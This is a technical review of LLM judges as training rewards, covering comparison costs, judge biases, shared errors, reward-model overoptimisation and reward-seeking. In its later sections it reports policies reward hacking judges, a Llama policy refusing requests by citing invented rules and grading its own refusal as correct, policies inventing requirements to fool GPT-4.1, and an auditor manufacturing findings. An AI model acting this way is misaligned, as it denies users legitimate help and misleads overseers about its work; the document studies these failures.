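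There is newer evidence that raters' priorities change as a policy improves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model. The company collected new human ratings of the latest version's responses every two weeks. When the model was weak, raters' overall preferences depended most on how well a response covered the request. Later, focus mattered more. Continuing to train on labels from the first month would have rewarded completeness even after the model's problem had become rambling.

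Fresh labels from a strong judge are expensive, so some researchers ration them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the policy and a cheap judge, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gave that judge written feedback during training. The paper uses training directly on Opus's scores as the upper limit for performance but describes it as impractical.

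### What comparisons cost

Comparing every pair of responses during training takes many more judge calls than scoring each response separately. For a group of 8 responses, pointwise judging takes 8 calls, comparing all pairs takes 28, and comparing all pairs in both orders takes 56. Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so they didn't run it at larger scale.

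Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, measured a similar penalty when training a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports in groups of 8. Pointwise training took 11.5 hours. All-pairs training took 88.6 hours, nearly eight times as long, with only three and a half times as many calls, so the number of calls understates the extra time. A simple knockout tournament took 59.7 hours even though it needed only 7 calls per prompt, fewer than pointwise scoring. Each comparison involves at least two long reports, and later rounds have to wait for earlier ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

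Tournaments can rank responses with far fewer comparisons than judging every pair. Zhang and colleagues, who trained travel-planning agents at Alibaba, first compare each response with one that the model wrote by always choosing its most likely next token. They use the results to seed a knockout tournament so that strong responses don't eliminate each other early. For N responses this takes 2N − 2 comparisons, or 14 for a group of 8, and the final ranks are converted into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0. Agents trained this way won 32.5 per cent of test comparisons against a baseline, almost the same as the 32.9 per cent for agents trained by comparing every pair. Agents trained with an unseeded double-elimination tournament of the same size won 30.2 per cent. *ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on the seeded tournament.

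Comparing every response with one reference takes even less compute. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, pick the reference at random from the group and give each response +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. If C is the reference, A and B earn +1 and D earns −1. If A is the reference, no response beats it, so every response gets −1 and the method discards the prompt as uninformative. They considered reusing the best response from an earlier round, but such a reference becomes outdated, just as a stored label does.

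Reflection AI compared each response once, against a fixed reference written in advance by another model. It kept the order of presentation the same for every response to a prompt, so that any advantage from position would cancel out within the group. The references had to be hard to beat, because the policy was already winning against easy ones when training began and had little left to learn from them.

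### When are pairs worth the cost?

The usual argument for comparing responses in pairs is that pointwise scores bunch together as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues describe groups with every score between 0.8 and 0.9, and in one example the judge's scores varied about as much across repeated attempts at the same response as across different responses. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when that is tiny, it enlarges whatever differences remain, including the noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. For example, scores of 7, 7, 6.8 and 6.6 give exactly the same advantages as 7, 7, 5 and 3.

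Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help by spreading the rewards out. But win rates don't reflect the size of the gaps either, since both sets of scores give 0.83, 0.83, 0.33 and 0. GRPO also rescales every group, so a wider spread can't help by itself. To be worth the compute, pairwise comparisons have to order close responses more reliably or stop one outlier from dominating the group. The spread does matter when developers add other terms to the reward. Reflection AI subtracted a penalty for long answers, and its pointwise scores used only about a quarter of the available range, which would have given the penalty more weight relative to quality.

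Four tests have compared the two kinds of reward in training. The best comparative method did better in all four, but most of the tests also changed something besides the kind of reward.

| Test | Pointwise reward | Comparative reward | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: images that match a prompt | 63.6 | 69.5 | Different judge models |
| Jia and colleagues: in-house writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 | A trained reward model against a judge that writes critiques |
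| Zhang and colleagues: travel planning, win rate in per cent | 16.4 | 41.8 | The pointwise judge assessed only the final answer, the pairwise judge also the steps |
| Yang and colleagues: research reports, after two passes through the data | 32.1 to 50.7 | 50.6 for all pairs; 46.0 to 55.1 for tournaments | The training judge also graded the test; one run per setting |

The most surprising result is from Jia and colleagues, whose less accurate judge produced the better writer on their own test. Their pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5 per cent of creative-writing pairs, against 64.7 per cent for the reward model. On the public WritingBench, the writer trained with the reward model scored higher, which they attribute to reward hacking. When they repeated the comparison from a stronger starting model, human reviewers preferred the pairwise version on 28 prompts and the other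 on 18, and called 120 equal, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

Yang and colleagues kept the judge constant, so theirs is the cleanest comparison of pairwise and pointwise methods. Comparing all pairs beat every pointwise method after one pass through the data, but its lead was gone after two, when it scored 50.6 and GDPO, a pointwise method that normalises the separate rewards before combining them, scored 50.7. The best of ten tournament settings scored higher than both, but the worst scored 46.0.

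Another remedy, which takes less compute and can be tried first, is to average the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons gave better measurements than plain scores, but that these weighted averages could match or beat the comparisons. Liu and colleagues used such averages as rewards in their pointwise training. But probabilities can deteriorate under training pressure. When Reflection AI used the judge's preference probabilities as the reward, they drifted to the extremes, and responses with little or no real advantage earned nearly the maximum. Using the judge's plain verdicts as the reward worked better.

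Pairwise comparisons are a poor choice when the size of a difference matters. Suppose explanation D told the patient to stop taking her blood thinner, and the judge scored it 0 instead of 3. With pointwise rewards, D's advantage would fall from −1.51 to −1.66, and C's would rise from −0.30 to 0.09. The win rates would not change, because D already lost every comparison. Graded comparisons recover some of the lost information. Reflection AI's judge chose among five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the strength of each preference across the group instead of counting wins.

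## Why do the labels carry the judge's errors?

All of these training methods treat the labels as true, so the policy can learn the judge's errors if they follow a pattern. Whether they do matters more than how many there are. A judge can mislabel one pair in five and still train a good policy if its errors have no pattern that the policy can learn, but far fewer errors can produce a bad policy if they have one.

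### Random errors

Suppose a share p of physicians prefer explanation A to explanation C, and a judge reproduces their verdicts except that it flips a share e of them at random. A label favours A either because a physician preferred A and the judge left the verdict alone, or because a physician preferred C and the judge flipped it. The share of labels that favour A is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

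If 90 per cent of physicians prefer A and the judge flips 20 per cent of verdicts, 74 per cent of the labels favour A. A reward model fitted to the true preference would have a gap of about 2.2 between the two rewards, and the noisy labels reduce this to about 1.05. A still gets the higher reward as long as the judge flips fewer than half of the verdicts.

The main drawback of noisy labels is that a developer needs about six times as many of them as clean ones to be equally sure that A is better. This is often affordable at less than a cent per label. But the labels have to come from many different prompts, because a judge that mislabels a pair will often mislabel it again.

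### Systematic errors

Now suppose the judge rewards quality plus a bonus for length, q + bL, where q is quality, L is length and b is the size of the bonus. It prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

σ(q₁ − q₂ + b(L₁ − L₂))

If response A is better than response C by 0.5, but C is 200 words longer and the judge adds a bonus of 0.5 per 100 words, the judge favours C by 0.5. It then labels C, the worse response, as better about 62 per cent of the time. The standard error of that figure is about five percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. Collecting more labels therefore makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

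Training on this reward lengthens the policy's responses until adding another word lowers quality by as much as it raises the bonus. Suppose quality peaks at 300 words and falls with the square of the excess, so that it is 0.1 below its peak at 400 words and 0.4 below at 500. The reward then peaks at 550 words, where quality is more than 0.6 below its peak.

A consistent error is harmless if it adds two points to every response's score, because training uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Errors do damage when they vary with something the policy can change, such as a response's length or tone, or whether it repeats a false claim that the judge scores as correct.

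### Length, position and style

Stronger judges are less biased, but they still have biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges with a fixed string of harmless padding. Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Reversing the order of the responses still changed 14.7 per cent of MiniMax's verdicts. Among the paper's eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often.

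Length bias is a greater danger in training than position bias. The policy can learn to write longer responses, but it can't control where they appear. A developer can also offset position bias by swapping the order of the responses, which doesn't correct length bias.

Judges also tend to favour their own style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias extends to models trained on the judge's writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the answers of these student models. The leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that both judges in a pair give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60 per cent of wins and Gemini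 gives it 40, the average is 50 and GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it.

The score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both high scores involve Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may simply write too much alike for either to favour its own student over the other's. Li and colleagues then varied the link between judge and student, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

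| How the judge is related to the student's training | Leakage score, per cent |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6 |
| A student of the judge wrote them | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9 |
| A model from another series of the same family wrote them | 2.8 |
| The judge only chose between responses, for DPO | 5.2 |
| The judge's answers served only as examples in the prompt | −2.7 |

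The second row shows that the judge's preferences can pass through an intermediate model almost undiminished. The 2.8 may be low partly because one of the judges was GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose verdicts are noisy. The DPO row is the most relevant to this report because the judge supplied only preference labels in that case. Labels passed on about a fifth as much bias as written answers did, though repeated rounds of training could increase the bias.

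The judges could not identify their own students' responses better than chance, so the bias doesn't depend on recognising them. Much of the bias came from surface features. When another model rewrote the responses to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Neutralising the format had nearly the same effect.

### Shared mistakes

A judge and a policy can also share false beliefs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions, both as multiple choice and in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model by

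(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement takes the two models' accuracy into account. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of answers even if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.5.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between resemblance and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice versions (51 per cent against 41 per cent). A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment of what is correct, so it will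 probably accept an answer that repeats its own mistake. In training, such a judge would reward the policy for adopting the mistake.

However, a policy doesn't have to inherit every error in its labels. In 180 training runs, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker models that had been tuned for the task. The stronger models started at 75.1 per cent accuracy and reached 82.5 after training, while the weaker models averaged 79.2. The gains were largest where the two models made different mistakes. Training on the true answers still did better, at 86.3 per cent.

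Newer tests have found less favouritism towards related models. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), each judge agreed least with human experts when it graded models from its own provider, which the paper interprets as evidence against leniency. Low agreement doesn't by itself show which way the errors went, but the Claude and Gemini judges were strict overall, wrongly failing about three items for every one they wrongly passed. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) got nearly the same ranking of judges when it measured their agreement with a GPT model as when it used a Claude model. These results may not contradict the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers and more on subjective ones.

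### Why don't more judges solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to average several judges. Think of each judge's error as a part that all the judges share plus a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the individual parts and leaves the shared part alone. If m judges have errors of equal variance that correlate at r, the variance of their average, as a fraction of a single judge's, is

r + (1 − r)/m

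Averaging ten judges with independent errors would cut the error variance to 0.1 times that of a single judge. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten cuts it only to 0.55, and averaging a thousand would still leave about 0.5.

Measured correlations are high enough for this to matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the formula gives 0.46, and the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The first five judges supplied 90 per cent of that value. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

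The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8. On two other datasets the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be readings that a sizeable minority would defend. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench's pairs of responses.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the votes within Qwen3 juries had a correlation of at least 0.94 on one test, and using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-judge jury drawn from its five best small judges, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Debate among the judges was no better than using the strongest one alone, because a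 judge that had been right could switch after seeing a confident wrong verdict.

More capable judges also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by Jev, a model proposed as a cheaper and faster judge. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three higher-tier language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the labels used to identify these errors may be wrong, since four judges rarely agree so completely against a correct label, but a developer who added those three judges would have corrected almost none of the errors. Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, so the problem may be growing.

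### How accurate are judges now?

Published scores on the best-known judge benchmarks are mostly for older models. JudgeBench uses difficult pairs of responses. It is commonly scored by giving credit only if the judge picks the better response in both orders in which the pair is shown, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9 per cent and OpenAI's o1-mini 64.2. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.5 per cent overall but only 56.9 on precise instruction-following. Developers have since replaced these models several times.

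Tests of 2026 models are narrower. In *Legal Research Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a kappa of 0.726 with the experts and GPT-5.4 had 0.715. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 and the experts disagreed on roughly one item in eight, judging from its kappa and how often each passed an item. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* compared judges with two stronger models instead of people. The best of the newest models there, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.60 on a combined measure of agreement. Size made a large difference. One 27-billion-parameter judge scored 0.45 against the GPT reference, and its 9-billion-parameter version scored 0.18. Small judges make the most errors, but they are tempting for training because it requires so many calls.

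High agreement also does not guarantee low bias. In the legal test, Gemini had a higher kappa than GPT-5.4, but its errors were heavily one-sided, while GPT-5.4's were fairly balanced, with 1.3 items wrongly failed for each one wrongly passed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 87 per cent agreement can misstate a model's average score by up to 13 percentage points in either direction.

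They also show how a fairly accurate judge can rank better models lower. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, while model Y answers those 80 and 10 others correctly. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, so it gives X 95, for the 80 right answers and the 15 mistakes they share. Y shares only 10 mistakes with the judge and gets 90, losing one mark for each additional question it answered correctly.

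### Training better judges

Developers can train the judge itself. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models on 22,000 pairs of answers in which the better answer was known. For mathematics problems, the worse answer was a wrong solution. For ordinary requests, a model altered the request, and its answer to the altered version served as the worse answer. The judge wrote out its reasoning and received a reward if it picked the better answer.

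This training improved the judges' assessment of correctness more than their ability to predict people's preferences. The 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 65.7 to 72.9 per cent on pairs with a checkable answer, but only from 65.9 to 66.3 per cent on pairs that people had ranked by preference. Position bias also fell but did not disappear. On the checkable pairs, the smaller judge changed its verdict with the order of the answers 44 per cent of the time before training and 37 per cent afterwards, or 29 per cent when it was rewarded only for being right in both orders. The larger judge still changed its verdict 22 per cent of the time after training.

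*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* trains a judge on people's written reasons for their preferences, which a reward for the right verdict ignores. One copy of the model is given the annotator's reason for preferring a response, and training moves the word-by-word probabilities of a copy without the reason towards those of the informed copy. In one example, the uninformed copy was about to judge a story on originality, while the annotator's comment about verifiable details shifted the informed copy towards correctness. The best version trained on only 30 per cent of word positions, leaving out those where the reason had made the informed copy most certain of a particular word.

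This judge was more accurate than the same 30-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, scoring 80.5 per cent against 74.1 on chat and 79.2 against 71.8 on factuality. On one of two mathematics tests it was less accurate, scoring 84.2 against 87.4. When both judges picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing, this judge's picks had a win rate of 63.2 per cent, against 55.6 for the other's, with Claude Sonnet 5 deciding the wins. The researchers didn't train a policy with either judge, so the benefit for training is still a reasonable guess.

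Both methods need labels, and a judge trained on preference labels also learns the errors in them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* by planting a bias in pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. They rewrote a share of the pairs so that the correct solution was also longer, or in a different format, and then tested the judges on pairs with the bias reversed. A judge trained to give only verdicts did much worse than one trained to give reasons as well, once more than about a fifth of the training pairs had the format bias or more than about a third had the length bias. An ordinary reward model was also more vulnerable than the judge that gave reasons.

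A judge's written reasons are only a partial safeguard against bias, because they can mislead a developer who checks them. As training made Ye and colleagues' judge more accurate, its reasons became less consistent with its verdicts. In one case it correctly preferred the better of two solutions, but it praised that solution's presentation and didn't mention the arithmetic error in the other.

Trained judges can also go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, note that these judges are often smaller, more accurate and more robust to common biases than prompted frontier models. But trained judges, like reward models, learn from older responses than the ones they have to judge.

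### Correcting a judge with human labels

Another approach is to leave the judge unchanged and measure its error on a small sample. Suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of 10,000 explanations. Physicians check another 200 and pass 70 per cent of them, while the judge passes 79 per cent of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on the sample is nine points too high. Subtracting nine points from 80 gives a corrected estimate of 71 per cent for the policy, which removes the bias from the average whatever its cause.

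The drawback is that the physicians' sample has to be large enough to measure the judge's error precisely. Dorner and colleagues prove that even the best unbiased correction of this kind makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the policy succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half and the limit is two. At best, then, 500 physicians' labels and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts can replace 1,000 physicians' labels.

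If the policy is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the judge misjudges 10 per cent of both good and bad responses, the judge wrongly fails 9 per cent of all responses and rightly fails another 9 per cent. Half of its failing verdicts are therefore wrong. The formula gives a factor of about 1.6.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is looser when judging is much easier than the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, each label could be worth up to four. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimate how often the judge wrongly passes or wrongly fails responses, and lets these rates differ between kinds of output.

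These methods correct a policy's average score, which helps with evaluation but much less with training. The policy learns from the differences between scores, and subtracting nine points from every response leaves those differences unchanged. A correction for training has to vary with the response. For example, a developer could estimate the length bonus b from human labels and subtract bL from each reward. That works only for biases that someone thinks to look for, and Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone can list them all.

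Li and colleagues tested several corrections to GPT-4's judgements, using human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than the other model. Adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Changing its prompt did not reduce the difference, which was 18.3 points.

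## What happens when a model is trained hard against a judge?

Early in training, a judge's errors do little damage because most of the responses it rewards are better. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, exploiting the judge's mistakes can become the easiest way to gain more reward. Researchers study this by training for longer than a careful developer would and scoring the responses separately with a reference judge.

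### Reward rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the classic measurements of what happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which they called the gold reward, rose and then fell.

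They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so the policy itself never changes. Reinforcement learning does change it. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves results at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at about 150 samples per prompt and reaches zero at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each update starts from the previous one. Its gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that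 distance.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. More labels helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance.

The distinction between random and systematic errors explains most of the curve's shape. Suppose the small model's score is true quality plus random noise of equal variance, both normally distributed. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better in true quality. Quality rises half as fast as the score, but more optimisation never lowers it. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain the decline, which Gao and colleagues expected to come mainly from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were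 always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO-type methods. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

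### How far do more labels help?

If the decline comes from an imperfect reward model, the obvious response is to buy more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their mathematical model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality across responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further from its starting point can't raise the ceiling.

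Because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, adding labels raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about a fifth. The theoretical model assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about any other, whereas a real reward model generalises between them. Even so, the predicted form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, who used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They optimised by selecting or reweighting responses, which is gentler than the reinforcement fine-tuning that most developers use.

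### Judges that reason

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and do better on judge benchmarks. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, whose GRPO settings appeared earlier, tested whether this advantage remains when a policy is trained against the judge.

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples for judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. A round of reinforcement learning then removed most of their rambling or badly formatted output.

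Three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were then trained against these judges in runs of up to 1,200 steps. A run with a reasoning judge took around 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which were used only for judging. During training, the reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and let the reference scores peak higher, much as larger reward models had in 2022. Even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent reward hacking, and adding a KL penalty didn't either.

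The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained on them kept improving their scores with the reference judge too, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then suddenly much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scores still fell in the end, though less severely.

The researchers found out why when they read the responses of the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter judge. In all of the 100 or so examples they inspected, the policy refused the user's request, cited an invented rule that forbade exactly that request, added text to make the response look finished, and then assessed its own refusal as correct. A patient who asked this policy about atrial fibrillation would probably learn nothing about her condition, and the reference judge might well give the response a high score.

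The judge's instructions already warned against such tricks, because they had appeared in a preliminary experiment. The researchers rewrote the instructions several more times, sometimes adding rules aimed at this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing prompts, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4), but only 39.1 per cent on the hard prompts. The two Qwen policies did less well, which the researchers attribute to the different starting models.

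Comparing responses in pairs did not prevent a model from learning to mislead judges. A Llama policy trained on win rates from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 on the hard prompts, close to o3 on both. Its responses included invented requirements that they satisfied, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request and mark the other response down for missing them. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer judges may be harder to mislead in this way. But the policy had only 8 billion parameters and misled much larger models.

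Gao and colleagues had left this possibility open. They thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. The Llama policy wasn't much larger than their largest policy, which had 6 billion parameters. It found its strategy by trial and error, and could have done so without understanding what it was doing.

### Why didn't the judge's accuracy predict this?

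A developer would normally choose between judges by comparing them on a fixed set of responses. Liu and colleagues did this with 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The resulting ranking poorly predicted what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
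| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, imitating the reference judge's long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitating the reference judge's long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained against them had opposite outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement was one of those that failed.

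A fixed test can't reveal much about the effects of training hard against a judge, because its responses come from models that were not trained against that judge. Training moves the policy towards responses the judge overrates. These may be so rare in the test set that the judge's mistakes on them barely affect its agreement score, but after 1,000 steps they can make up nearly all of the policy's output.

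Better criteria improved the judge's verdicts on ordinary responses but did not make it safe to optimise against. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both to learn to score and to supply rewards. Before any fine-tuning, the rubrics raised its agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning the gain was much smaller, from 87.8 to 89.7, presumably because the judge had already learned most of what the rubrics contained. The policies trained on it reached high rewards but still ended in hacking. Liu and colleagues tried only one kind of automatically written rubric and one size of judge, so other rubrics could do better.

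They conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential, and that more reasoning is better. Models hacked more severely when trained against judges that imitated its short reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens, than against judges that imitated its medium-length reasoning of about 200 tokens. The best judges wrote nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

The same results also have a less flattering explanation. A judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning probably picks up its blind spots too, so a policy that learns to fool the imitator will also fool the original, and the original's scores for it will keep rising. A judge that developed its own way of reasoning has different blind spots, so the reference judge catches a policy that exploits them. The policies in the table's last two rows may therefore have hacked at least as much as the others, but in a way that the reference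 judge couldn't detect. Some of the slow improvement before step 700 may have been real, but the reference judge's scores alone can't show how much.

### How much carries over to real training?

These experiments treat a model's judgments as the truth. Their strength is that they can make thousands of measurements, which is practical only if a model replaces the human judge. Their main weakness, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that they leave out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues defined the gold reward as correct. Liu and colleagues made the same assumption and got the wrong answer, which they noticed only because they read the outputs.

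The small scale may matter less than it seems. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. Two sizes are too few to extrapolate from with confidence, though, and a frontier model could find subtler strategies than refusing every request. A developer who reads a few responses would spot an invented rule, but would be much less likely to notice one wrong dose in a careful-sounding explanation of atrial fibrillation.

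Hard training against a judge can also succeed. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. Two pointwise rewards, which scored each investigation on its own, failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was more robust. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

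The setting was unusually favourable because the researchers had planted the hidden behaviour and knew what a good investigation should find. They also had to include models with no hidden behaviour, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms.

### From exploiting errors to seeking reward

A policy that has learned a trick for one judge is a limited problem, because a developer can replace the judge. It would be worse if training taught the policy to work out what any grader rewards and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

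Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that hacked its reward by spinning a boat in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might decide not to cheat on a software test because it expects the grader to notice. It behaves as intended, but its good behaviour depends on the grader. The Llama policy hacked its reward, but it is unknown whether it was seeking reward.

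Because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, Højmark and colleagues had to separate the two motives. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in the Python programming language) while users or developers prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

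grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

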